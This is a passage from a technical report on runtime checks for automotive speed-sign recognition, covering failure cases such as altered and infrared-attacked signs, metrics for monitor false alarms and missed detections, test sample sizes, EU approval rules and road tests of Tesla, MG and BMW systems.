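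An outdated country setting can mislead two checks at once. In the earlier example, a car in Ireland still has the British setting and takes a 60 km/h sign to mean 60 mph. The British catalogue does not catch this error because it contains a 60 sign. If the map has no limit for that road, the layer may fall back on the national limit for the chosen country. For an ordinary British country road this is also 60 mph, so it appears to confirm the reading. Kia says its system may go wrong when the car crosses a border or the country is changed in the menu.

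Combining sources can also hide a fault. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that software can compensate for a degraded sensor without identifying which sensor is at fault. They have released a toolkit with 94 routines that add faults to recorded camera, lidar and radar data. A manufacturer could use the toolkit to find which checks fail together, but would need other tests for errors in the map or the satellite position.

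### Deliberately altered signs

In 2020 the security company McAfee reported that two Teslas built in 2016, a Model S and a Model X, had read an altered 35 mph sign as 85. Both cars used a camera with Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip. When the driver engaged the cruise control, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the testers braked well before it reached that speed.

McAfee briefly tested a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera, which did not appear to make the same mistake. It called its work "highly academic", and Wang and colleagues later found that most altered signs that fool laboratory software did not fool the production cars they tested. The McAfee result is still a useful test case for runtime checks. The alteration was on a real sign in a normal position and lasted the whole approach, so neither voting nor the position checks would have stopped the reading of 85.

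A catalogue of valid speed limits might have rejected the 85 mph reading. The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020) notes that 85 mph limits "aren't exactly routine". A toll road in Texas has one, so a catalogue for the whole United States has to include 85, but state catalogues would reject it almost everywhere.

A map with the correct limit of 35 would have been the most reliable check because, as in case A, even a score of 0.99 would not outweigh it. On a road without map data, the layer uses only the score, and 0.99 would be enough to accept the reading. Nexar's comparison in Phoenix suggests that such gaps in map data can be common.

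Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, used infrared light, which people cannot see but some cameras can detect, to alter the appearance of a stop sign and a German 30 sign. In their main indoor tests of the 30 sign, two networks misread 41 to 100 per cent of frames at distances of 10 to 20 m, but only 2 to 17 per cent at 5 m. The correct readings may come too late, because a car at 50 km/h covers the distance from 10 m to 5 m in 0.36 seconds, enough time for about two readings at five frames a second.

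The most common wrong reading was "no vehicles", a sign that closes a road to all vehicles. The action check could reject this reading on a road full of moving traffic, but the car would still need to know what the sign actually is. A segment map can supply the answer if the sign is a 30 speed limit, but only a sign-level map can if it is a stop sign. Without a sign-level map, the car may drive into the junction even after the check rejects the wrong reading.

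Kühr and colleagues also tested two defences, the first of which was an infrared filter on the camera. In one set-up, both networks misread every image taken without the filter and read every image correctly with it. But a filter can make a camera less useful in low light and may be impractical to fit to cars already on the road. The second defence was software that detects the colour traces infrared light leaves on a particular sensor. It flagged between 55 and 99 per cent of altered images, depending on the test, with two false alarms in about 27,000 normal images. The experiments used laboratory networks and a camera without a filter, so they do not show how often a complete car would fail.

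An alteration can also delay detection. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025) used the driving simulator CARLA to test a car approaching an altered stop sign at 85 km/h. The car detected the sign late and stopped about 10 m beyond it. When the software adjusted the braking to the speed and the remaining distance, the car stopped about 7 m before the sign. With a side camera that triggered full braking, it stopped about 3 m before the sign.

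Both defences depend on some camera detecting the sign in time, and the front and side cameras both view the same altered sign. The defences may also require hard braking. In three of five further runs with both defences, the car began to brake 35 m before the altered sign. Stopping from 85 km/h in that distance requires a deceleration of about 8 m/s², nearly an emergency stop, which is risky with traffic close behind.

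### What each check catches

The table rates each check separately and assumes its stored data are correct, except where the error is in the data or the country setting. "Caught" means the check normally exposes the error. The map is rated only "sometimes" when the wrong reading is lower than the limit in the map, because the layer may accept the reading despite the disagreement. A missed temporary sign is the only error that gets past all six checks.

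| Error | Threshold | Frames | Size and position | Catalogue | Map | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed permanent sign | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Sometimes | Missed |
| Missed temporary sign | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Brief misreading, limit too high | Sometimes | Caught | Missed | Sometimes | Caught | Sometimes |
| Lasting misreading, limit too high | Sometimes | Missed | Missed | Sometimes | Caught | Sometimes |
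| Lasting misreading, limit too low | Sometimes | Missed | Missed | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Speed sticker on a moving truck | Sometimes | Sometimes | Caught | Missed | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Sign for an exit or parallel road | Missed | Missed | Sometimes | Missed | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Lorry limit with its plate overlooked | Missed | Missed | Missed | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
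| Misreading that is also in the map | Sometimes | Missed | Missed | Sometimes | Missed | Sometimes |
| Wrong unit from an old country setting | Missed | Missed | Missed | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Altered 35 mph sign read as 85 | Sometimes | Missed | Missed | Sometimes | Caught | Sometimes |
| Altered stop sign detected too late | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Sometimes | Missed |

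## Measuring false alarms and missed detections

To decide whether a check layer is good enough for a car, a manufacturer has to count how many wrong readings the layer stops and how many correct ones it rejects. This requires drives on which someone has recorded the true signs.

### Four outcomes

Suppose the camera software produces 10,000 readings, of which 300 are wrong. The check layer rejects or flags 90 per cent of the wrong readings and 5 per cent of the correct ones.

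| | Rejected or flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reading | 270 true alarms | 30 missed detections | 300 |
| Correct reading | 485 false alarms | 9,215 correct acceptances | 9,700 |
| Total | 755 | 9,245 | 10,000 |

Three rates follow from the table:

missed detection rate = missed detections / wrong readings = 30 / 300 = 10%

false alarm rate = false alarms / correct readings = 485 / 9,700 = 5%

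precision = true alarms / all alarms = 270 / 755 = 36%.

Nearly two in three alarms are false, but the layer reduces the error rate among accepted readings from 3 per cent to 0.32 per cent (30 of 9,245).

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of readings that are wrong before any check. Here is the same layer behind three different cameras:

| Wrong readings in 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
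|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 300 | 270 | 485 | 36% |
| 30 | 27 | 499 | 5% |

A better camera makes the alarms less trustworthy, even though the checking layer is the same. A worse camera can make a poor check look better than it is. In the invented test of 1,000 signs used earlier, a confidence threshold of 0.95 had a precision of 35 per cent, almost the same as here, but it caught only 84 per cent of the wrong readings and rejected 22 per cent of the correct ones. Its precision was that high only because the classifier was wrong 12.6 per cent of the time.

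### Moving the threshold

Most checks produce a score, and the manufacturer can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the threshold. The same 1,000 signs give these pairs:

| Confidence threshold | Wrong readings caught | Correct readings rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 24% | 1% |
| 0.80 | 56% | 6% |
| 0.95 | 84% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 94% | 55% |
| Reject everything | 100% | 100% |

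Plotting the first percentage against the second gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is the AUROC, the measure used earlier for unfamiliar images. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.86, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect check.

Another common measure is the false alarm rate at a fixed detection rate. To catch 95 per cent of the wrong readings, this check would have to reject about 65 per cent of the correct ones, which is hard to tell from its area under the curve of 0.86.

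*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) reports both measures for a monitor that flags frames in which a laser-based object detector has missed a road user ahead. The best version had an area under the ROC curve of 0.704. When set to catch 95 per cent of the frames with a miss, it also raised a false alarm on 75.9 per cent of the frames without one. The detector missed something in about 15 per cent of the test frames, so an alarm at that setting raises the probability of a miss only from 15 to 18 per cent. One measure can also improve without the other. Using four frames instead of one raised the area for one version of the monitor from 0.679 to 0.692, but its false alarm rate at 95 per cent detection stayed at about 83 per cent.

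The area under the curve is least informative when wrong readings are rare. If 3 per cent of readings are wrong, even a check that catches all of them raises more false alarms than true ones once its false alarm rate passes 3.1 per cent. Only the far left of the curve is then much use, but the area weights the whole width equally. It can therefore hide large differences between checks, as two invented examples show. Check X catches 80 per cent of wrong readings before its first false alarm and then improves slowly. Check Y improves steadily and catches all wrong readings at a false alarm rate of 20 per cent.

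| | Check X | Check Y |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Wrong readings caught at a 1% false alarm rate | 80% | 5% |
| Precision at that point, with 3% of readings wrong | 71% | 13% |
| False alarm rate needed to catch 95% | 75% | 19% |

X is far better for a driver aid that must not annoy people, while Y is better for a car that must catch nearly everything and can respond to an alarm harmlessly.

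A good curve also doesn't guarantee that the manufacturer will choose a good threshold. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tuned thresholds for 24 monitors of image classifiers, each against nine kinds of disturbance such as blur, unfamiliar objects and deliberate attacks. They first chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which in 116 of 864 runs produced a monitor that rejected every image. This can happen when the classifier makes many errors on the tuning data. If four out of five predictions are wrong, a monitor that rejects everything has a precision of 80 per cent, a detection rate of 100 per cent and an F1 score of 0.89.

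Dang and colleagues used the geometric mean of the detection rate and the share of correct predictions accepted, so a monitor that rejects everything scores zero. The thresholds still worked best when the tuning data included the disturbance the monitor would later face, and adding a mixture of other disturbances did not reliably make up for its absence. A threshold tuned on rain and blur may therefore be wrong for mud or infrared light.

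### Frames, signs and kilometres

The results also depend on whether a reading means one frame or one sign. Suppose a car passes 1,000 signs and films each in ten frames, and the classifier labels 300 of the 10,000 frames wrongly. It gets one frame wrong on each of 250 signs and all ten frames wrong on each of five others. Suppose a check catches all 250 single-frame errors but flags only two of the five signs misread in every frame. It then misses 10% of the wrong frames, but 60% of the signs that were misread throughout.

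| Unit | Wrong | Caught | Missed detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | 300 | 270 | 10% |
| Sign, after a majority vote | 5 | 2 | 60% |

The vote would have removed the isolated errors anyway. A per-frame score still counts them as successes for the check, which makes it hard to see that the check fails on most of the signs that matter.

The effect of false alarms also depends on how they are spread across signs. If 485 false alarms fall on 485 different signs, each sign still has nine good frames and the car loses no correct readings. If they cover every frame of about 49 signs, the car loses about 49 correct readings.

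An error rate per kilometre also depends on how many signs the road has. If the drive was 500 km long, the check accepted three wrong signs in that distance, or 0.6 per 100 km. On a route with five times as many signs, the same software would accept 3 wrong signs per 100 km. The EU's road test for speed assistance also uses distance to weight errors, so a wrong limit counts for more the greater the distance it lasts.

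Counting only changes of speed limit leaves out repeaters, the signs that repeat the limit already in force. If 600 of the 1,000 signs are repeaters and the 49 rejected signs include the same proportion of them, only about 20 of the rejections can leave the car with an old limit. This count is closest to what the driver notices, but it misses any repeater misread as a new limit.

Aviation engineers start from the failure rate that is acceptable per flight and work back to the performance needed on each image. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) considers a camera system that warns pilots about no-entry signs at airports. The safety assessment allows its recognition software four failures in 10,000 flights, or two in 10,000 signs, because an aircraft encounters an average of two such signs per flight. The software examines 12 images of a sign and confirms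 it once enough of them contain a detection. If six detections were enough and each image had an independent 10 per cent chance of a miss, the software would overlook only about one sign in 20,000, which meets the target. If all 12 images failed together, it would overlook one sign in ten, which is 500 times the allowed rate.

### Wrong readings and unusual images

Many published monitors are designed to detect images that differ from the training data, and they are tested on how well they do so. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should instead be scored on how well it detects the classifier's errors, because the classifier may label an unusual image correctly or get an ordinary one wrong.

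To measure the difference, the researchers simulated a perfect detector of unusual images, which is easy in a test because they know which images they added. They applied it to two kinds of network and 27 sets of unusual images. When the unusual images showed new kinds of object, the detector still missed more than 7 per cent of the classifier's errors in most tests, because those errors were on ordinary images. It missed more when the unusual images were altered versions of ordinary ones.

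A perfect detector of unusual images would reject many correct answers. In one example, Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of photographs until a network's accuracy fell from 94 to 80 per cent. If all the brightened images count as unusual, the detector rejects every one, and four out of five of those rejections are false alarms because the network's answer was correct. The ranking of six real monitors also changed with the scoring method, so a manufacturer that compared them by how well they detect unusual images could choose the wrong one.

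Kirchheim and Ortmeier's results on German signs, areas of about 99 per cent, come from this kind of test. A worn 30 sign in good light is an ordinary image, and if the classifier reads it as 80, those results do not predict whether the monitor will flag the error. Detecting unusual images still helps with some errors, such as when Mishra and colleagues' system mistook a decorative board for a direction sign. But a test of the method should include misread ordinary signs and count how many the method catches.

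### Safety gained, hazard remaining and availability lost

Members of the same Toulouse group proposed three measures that apply to any monitor. In their simplest form, they divide the counts in the two-by-two table by the total number of readings:

safety gain = true alarms / all readings = 270 / 10,000 = 0.027

residual hazard = missed detections / all readings = 30 / 10,000 = 0.003

availability cost = false alarms / all readings = 485 / 10,000 = 0.0485.

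The first two add up to 0.03, the error rate without the layer. Since all three have the same denominator, a manufacturer can see directly that this layer rejects about 1.8 correct readings for each wrong one.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) gives the general form, which replaces the counts with two scores for what happens after each reading, one for safety and one for the progress of the journey. Safety gain is then the average improvement in the safety score when the monitor is on. The scores can reflect how serious each error is. Guerin and colleagues note that reading a 30 sign as 20 is less serious than reading a stop sign as 30.

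Suppose 60 of the 300 wrong readings are severe and count 10 points each, and the other 240 are minor and count 1 point each. The total hazard is 840 points. If the layer catches all the minor errors and half the severe ones, it catches 270 of the 300 errors, or 90 per cent, but removes only 540 points, or 64 per cent of the hazard.

The general form can also count a false alarm as a danger. Guerin and colleagues give the example of a drone in an emergency landing, where rejecting a safe landing zone may leave only worse ones. In Case B, rejecting a correct reading of 30 km/h can likewise leave the car at 50 km/h beside a road crew. If the fallback limit is too high after 10 per cent of the 485 false alarms, the layer creates about 49 dangerous limits, more than the 30 wrong readings it lets through.

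Guerin and colleagues used a driving simulator to test how much the choice of score matters. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and a camera-based system had to brake. A monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if objects appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with faults such as smoke, glare and missing pixels.

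| What the score counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in each frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught three quarters of the errors when counted by frame, with few false alarms, but it prevented only half of the accidents. The car also lost 80 per cent of its driving time, because a single alarm stopped it for the rest of the run. A layer that only discards a sign reading would disrupt driving far less, so little can be inferred about road signs from the 80 per cent figure. The experiment does show that how much an alarm disrupts driving depends on how the car responds, which a count of frames doesn't measure.

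*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) used the three measures for a monitor of driving software. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) used them to compare monitors for software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude, another checked the appearance of the image, and the third checked the network's internal values. The software was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the images.

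| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Image appearance | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Internal values | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

The three monitors caught largely different errors, so together they caught nearly half of them all. But they also rejected 39 per cent of the images the software handled correctly, and fewer than one rejection in four was justified. Dario and colleagues consider the availability too low for safety-critical use.

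Safety gain can be misleading if reported alone. When Dario and colleagues added light noise to the images, the appearance monitor caught every error by rejecting 99.8 per cent of all images, about two thirds of which the software had processed correctly.

### Four ways to test

**Recorded drives** contain real signs, weather and mistakes, and engineers can replay them through each new version of the software. They must use the map that the car had on the day of the recording. A current map would include signs that were new at the time, so the test would miss conflicts like the one in case B. People also have to label the true signs. A recording with few wrong readings gives only a rough missed detection rate. Recordings also can't show what would have happened if the car had slowed down, because the footage stays the same.

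Engineers can produce many wrong readings by **injecting faults**, such as replacing a 30 with an 80, blurring an image or shifting the satellite position. RoboticLab's *Validation Approaches*, a teaching page on testing automated vehicles, also suggests interrupting the satellite signal and moving lane markings in the map. These tests measure how well a check catches the chosen faults, but they don't show how common those faults are or which faults the engineers overlooked.

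Precision measured in such a test is particularly unreliable. In Roßbach and Leuschel's first railway test, the smallest detector misread 15 per cent of the distorted signals, and about 55 per cent of the monitor's rejections were justified. If the detector had misread only 3 per cent, that share would be about 17 per cent with the same monitor.

Simulation supplies the true position of every object, and engineers can repeat a scene exactly with the check on and off. RoboticLab recommends running many simple simulations to find risky combinations, repeating the worst in a detailed simulation and taking a few to a test track. The results depend on what the engineers put in. Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues set the miss rate of their simulated cameras themselves, so their simulation cannot test how often real cameras miss signs. Computer-generated images may also lack the dirt, wear and odd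 reflections that cause misreadings.

**Silent operation** means running the check in customers' cars without letting it affect the driving. Tesla announced such a "shadow mode" after a fatal accident in 2016. A fleet can collect rare situations that no test team would find, but the car has no record of the true sign. When it reports that camera and map disagree, someone must find out which was right. If both have the same wrong limit, the car reports nothing. Silent operation also cannot measure how drivers would respond to the alarms.

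Before any of these, developers often run a small demonstration to see whether the logic works. Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) used a one-eighth-scale model car for this in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*. Their monitor compares the objects found by a camera with those found by a laser-based sensor. Within a zone around the car, the objects must match in type, distance, width and height.

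The car stood still in three staged scenes. In the first, only the laser-based sensor detected a wooden pedestrian, but the pedestrian was outside the zone, so the monitor correctly raised no alarm. In the second, the pedestrian was inside the zone and the monitor reported a conflict. In the third, both sensors detected a traffic light and the monitor accepted it.

All three results were as intended, which is useful evidence that the program follows its design, but they can't be used to estimate error rates. Only one scene contained a conflict, and one success out of one is compatible with a missed detection rate of up to 95 per cent. The scenes also left out the hardest case for this design, in which both sensors miss a pedestrian and the monitor would report agreement because both lists are empty.

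### How many wrong readings a test needs

Suppose a check catches every wrong reading in a test. If its true missed detection rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent wrong readings is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

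| Wrong readings, all caught | Upper bound on the missed detection rate | Readings needed if 3% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |

If the check misses even one wrong reading, the number of wrong readings needed to establish the 1 per cent bound rises from about 300 to about 470. A better camera also makes the bound harder to establish, because it produces fewer wrong readings to test. If only 0.3 per cent of readings are wrong, it takes 100,000 readings to collect 300 errors. The false alarm rate is much easier to measure, because correct readings are plentiful. With 485 false alarms in 9,700 correct readings, the margin of error is less than half a percentage point.

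The wrong readings used to test a check must be independent, so 300 frames of one muddy sign count as one error. They must also resemble the errors that will occur on the road. A test with 290 misread speed limits and ten misread stop signs provides almost no evidence of how well the check works on stop signs, even if it catches all 300 errors.

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) work through a stricter example in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*. A system may overlook at most 0.2 per cent of stop signs, and the manufacturer wants 99.99 per cent confidence that it meets this target. To reach that confidence in a test with 100,000 images of stop signs, the system must overlook fewer than 149, rather than the 200 that 0.2 per cent would allow.

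A runtime check can relax that requirement by catching some of the misses, but the manufacturer may claim only the detection rate that the test supports. If the system overlooks about 200 signs and the check catches 85 of them, the observed detection rate is 42.5 per cent. At 99.99 per cent confidence, however, Kläs and colleagues can claim a rate of only about 30 per cent.

Labelling errors also reduce the number of overlooked signs that can be permitted. Kläs and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every wrong label hides a failure. If people have labelled 0.1 per cent of the images wrongly, the permitted number drops from 149 to 64. For a very reliable system, more careful labelling may help more than additional driving.

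### What the ISO standards ask for

Two International Organization for Standardization (ISO) documents apply to this kind of evidence. According to RoboticLab, both extend ISO 26262, the standard on faults in vehicle electronics, to cover the uncertainty and performance limits of AI.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing is broken, such as a working camera misreading a sign in low sun. It calls for the manufacturer to identify the conditions that trigger such hazards, test the system under them, and show that the remaining risk, including the risk from unforeseen situations, is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components in road vehicles and calls for safety requirements for each component, control over training and test data, a safety argument backed by evidence, and monitoring once the vehicles are in use. Neither document sets a maximum missed detection rate for a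 sign check, so the manufacturer has to choose and justify one.

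## How systems in production cars perform on the road

Road tests of production cars score the speed limit shown to the driver. The tester can't tell what the camera software read or whether a check layer accepted it. A wrong limit may come from a misreading that the check layer accepted, a correct reading that it rejected, a missed sign or an outdated map. These tests therefore don't give a false alarm rate or a missed detection rate.

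Road tests show how many errors remain after all the car's checks, and some errors indicate where the fault lies. If a car displays a limit that no road in the country has, it either has no filter for impossible values or uses the wrong list. If it briefly displays the correct limit and then a wrong one, the camera read the sign and a later stage discarded the reading.

### The EU approval test

The European Commission's rules require the speed assistance in a new car model to pass tests with individual signs and a long drive on public roads. In the main sign test, the car drives past at least three numerical signs, including an electronic one, above the posted speed. It must display each limit within 2.0 seconds of passing the sign, provided it had a clear view of the sign for at least 1.0 second. A car travels 28 metres in two seconds at 50 km/h and 72 metres at 130 km/h. A similar test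 covers signs that set a limit without showing it, such as town signs.

One second is short for a check that votes over several frames. A detector that runs five times a second, like the one Mishra and colleagues built, produces only five labels in that time. The layer can run the map and action checks in the two seconds after the car passes the sign, but it will get no more images of the sign.

The long drive is normally 400 km on a route that ends where it began. Towns, country roads and motorways must each make up at least a quarter of it, and at least 15 per cent must be in darkness. The score is

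distance with the correct limit / total distance × 100%.

The car must show the correct limit for at least 90 per cent of the total distance and 80 per cent of the distance on each type of road. On a 400 km route, it can therefore show a wrong limit for up to 40 km, and if 100 km of the route is in towns, up to 20 km of those errors can occur there. The manufacturer, the testers and the approval authority agree on the route beforehand, and the testers may accept the manufacturer's own data for parts of the drive.

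The performance requirements leave out many difficult conditions:

- signs with significant fading, bending, cracks or vandalism
- signs partly or fully hidden by leaves, snow or dirt
- signs whose design, size or position does not meet national standards
- signs in clear view for less than a second
- direct, blinding sunlight
- fog, heavy rain, snow or other weather that makes signs hard to see
- national limits that vary with conditions such as the time of day, the weather or a trailer, if the system cannot take these into account.

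If mud caused the misreading in case A, the test would not cover that sign. A manufacturer can therefore pass the test without any check that catches misreadings caused by dirt or fog.

In a 100-day trial of Tesla's supervised driving system, the people in the car had to intervene more than 90 per cent of the time at time-restricted speed limits such as school zones (University of Queensland, 2026). One evening, the car obeyed a school-zone limit long after school hours. Even if the camera reads such a sign correctly and the catalogue contains it, the check layer would also need the current time and the hours on the plate to tell whether the limit applies.

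### Thatcham's tests of three cars

Thatcham Research drove an MG ZS, a Tesla Model Y and a BMW i5 a total of just over 4,500 miles on many kinds of road over more than three weeks, according to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*. Thatcham scored each car by distance, as in the EU test, and by event, checking whether the car displayed the correct limit each time the limit changed.

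| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

All three cars had the correct limit for more than 90 per cent of the distance driven, which is the EU's threshold, but the MG had the wrong limit after about one in four speed limit changes. The cars were driven on British roads, and the EU rules cover performance only on EU roads, so the figures don't show how the cars would score in the approval test. Three cars are also too few to represent the market.

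An invented route of 100 km shows how the scores can drift so far apart:

| Road | Distance | Changes of limit | Wrong limits | Distance with wrong limit | Correct by distance | Correct by change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 25 km | 24 | 7 | 3.5 km | 86% | 71% |
| Country | 35 km | 12 | 2 | 3 km | 91% | 83% |
| Motorway | 40 km | 4 | 1 | 2 km | 95% | 75% |
| Total | 100 km | 40 | 10 | 8.5 km | 91.5% | 75% |

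This car would meet the EU's distance requirements, with scores close to the MG's. Its wrong limits last 0.85 km on average, while the average limit on the route lasts 2.5 km. The two scores are related by

share of distance wrong = share of changes wrong × (average length of a wrong limit / average length of all limits)

which here gives 25% × 0.85 / 2.5 = 8.5%. Seven of the ten errors are in towns, where people are most likely to be on foot, but a single long motorway stretch with the correct limit outweighs them all in the distance score.

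The same formula, applied to Thatcham's figures, suggests that a wrong limit lasted about a third as long as the average limit in the MG, a sixth in the BMW and an eighth in the Tesla. The cars may have made most of their errors on short stretches, or they may have displayed the right limit late, and these explanations have different consequences for a check layer. On the invented route, a car that was always 100 metres late would still score 96 per cent by distance but could score zero by event, depending on how much delay the tester allows.

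Neither score measures the size of the errors. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham, told Auto Express that when the Tesla was wrong, it was usually 10 mph too high or too low, whereas the BMW's errors were much larger. The Tesla was wrong at 17.4 per cent of changes and the BMW at 9.7 per cent. If the BMW's errors averaged more than about 18 mph, its average error over all changes would be larger than the Tesla's, despite its better scores.

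Al-Ani also said that the Tesla struggled with LED signs and on country roads, where its map data was poorer. A map check would also be weakest on those roads.

The clearest evidence about checks is that all three cars displayed limits that are not legal in the UK, including several instances of 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph (Awan, 2026, *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*). Thatcham wants manufacturers to filter out such values, as the catalogue check does. Some of the low values may have been read correctly, because 5 and 10 mph signs are common in car parks and on private land beside the road, but the filter would reject those too. Filtering might not raise the scores much, because the car would still have to find the correct limit.

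Thatcham wants regulators to add scoring by event to the approval test, and Al-Ani suggests a minimum of 90 per cent, which only the BMW would have reached. The car-safety rating programme Euro NCAP is less strict. Its draft protocol (Euro NCAP, 2024) offers two points each for distance and event scores above 80 per cent, out of 12 points for speed limit information. With Thatcham's figures, the MG would get two of those four accuracy points and the other two cars would get all four. Euro NCAP's road tests will cover around 1,200 miles in at least three countries, according to Autocar, so a system tuned to one country's signs should have more trouble passing.

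### Tesla's supervised system in Belgium

The Belgian test of Tesla's supervised system focused on short, slow streets, which contribute little to a score based on distance. Johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) summarises the results for 30 km/h zones, residential zones with a limit of 20 km/h, and cycle streets, where drivers may not overtake cyclists. Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* explains that the group used one Model 3 with software version 14.2.2.6 in standard mode, with no added allowance above the speed limit.

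| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| 30 km/h stretches in Brussels where the car exceeded the limit | 16 of 29 (55%) |
| Stretches where it displayed too high a limit | About 90% |
| 20 km/h zones where it exceeded the limit | 5 of 12 (42%) |

The group's summary gives 44 km/h as the average speed on the 16 stretches. Carscoops describes it more specifically as the average of the highest speeds the car reached on each stretch, so the car was not necessarily cruising at 44 km/h.

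Sometimes the screen briefly showed the 30 sign and then went back to a limit of 50, which looks like case B with the wrong outcome. Possible causes include an old map and a rule that restores the usual town limit too soon after a sign. The test doesn't show which cause was responsible, or whether Tesla has a separate check layer.

The displayed limit and the car's speed also have to be considered separately. If the car displayed too high a limit on about 26 of the 29 stretches but exceeded 30 km/h on only 16, it kept to the real limit on at least ten stretches where the display was wrong. Traffic or a narrow street may have kept its speed down.

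The group chose the 29 stretches itself. Even if they had been a random sample of Brussels streets, the true share on which this car speeds could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. The group also said the car behaved cautiously and courteously towards pedestrians and cyclists.

Tesla did not respond to questions from Reuters, whose report Claims Journal carried. Tesla's own study of speeding found that cars using the system match the speed of surrounding traffic. Both findings can be true, because a car that matches traffic will often be speeding where most drivers speed. BRF's *Zu schnelles Autofahren bleibt ein Problem* reports research by the Belgian road-safety institute Vias in which well over half of drivers exceeded the limit in 30 km/h zones. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of data on the system, acknowledges a weakness in Tesla's comparisons. Drivers choose where and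 when to switch the system on, so journeys that use it may differ from the ones people drive themselves. A further study on fixed routes in six European cities partly addresses this.

Johanna.be sent its report to the RDW, the Dutch authority that first approved the system in Europe, and to the Flemish transport ministry, and asked both to reconsider their approvals. The RDW said it would consider the report in its monitoring. A spokesperson for the ministry called the software a learning system and said that the driver remains fully responsible. Drivers have more difficulty exercising that responsibility when the screen displays 50 in a 30 zone. An EU-wide vote on the system, once expected on 6 October, may take place on 15 December, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026).

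### What drivers do with wrong warnings

A driver who never exceeds the real limit gets a speeding warning only when the car has the limit wrong. If such a driver passes 100 changes of limit in a week, always travelling at the limit, and half of the wrong limits are too low, a car with the MG's event score would show about 26 wrong limits and give 13 false warnings. A car with the BMW's score would show about ten wrong limits and give five false warnings. The limits that are too high produce no warning, and the driver may not notice them.

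Under the EU's timing rules, a false warning sounds sooner when the displayed limit is far too low. In a car that warns by sound, a light must flash within 1.5 seconds of the car exceeding the displayed limit. The sound follows after six seconds if the car is slightly over the limit, or after three if it is at least 30 per cent over. A driver doing 120 km/h on a motorway hears the sound after six seconds if the car displays 110, and after three if it displays 30. A check layer that withdraws the false 30 within those three seconds can still prevent the sound, which may last up to five seconds.

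Drivers can switch off the whole system or only the warnings, but it comes back on the next time the car starts. Al-Ani told Auto Express that errors like the MG's are why people turn it off, although he didn't say how many do.

Surveys of driver assistance in general are consistent with this. Auto Bild's *Assistenzsysteme im Auto* reports that only 35 per cent of drivers are "very satisfied" with their assistance systems and that false alarms reduce acceptance. In a survey by the insurer Allianz, half of lorry drivers switched assistance systems off, according to Autohaus' *Allianz Umfrage*. Neither figure is specific to speed warnings. *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026), a draft from the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), cites a 2025 survey in which about half of drivers said they would accept a system that actively slowed the car. That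 survey measured willingness before drivers had experienced any needless braking.

Better figures should come from the manufacturers. The European Commission requires them to report the share of time or distance that people drive with ISA on and off, with separate figures for sound, vibration, pedal feedback and speed control. They must also report how often drivers observe or override the displayed limit. Approval authorities had to combine the figures and send them to the Commission in July 2024, then at least every six months for two years. In a recital, the Commission set the end of 2025 as the deadline for assessing how well the different kinds of feedback work.

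These figures can show which kind of warning drivers tolerate best, but manufacturers do not have to report whether the displayed limit was correct. A driver who ignores an incorrect 30 limit on a motorway and one who speeds past a school both count as overriding the limit.
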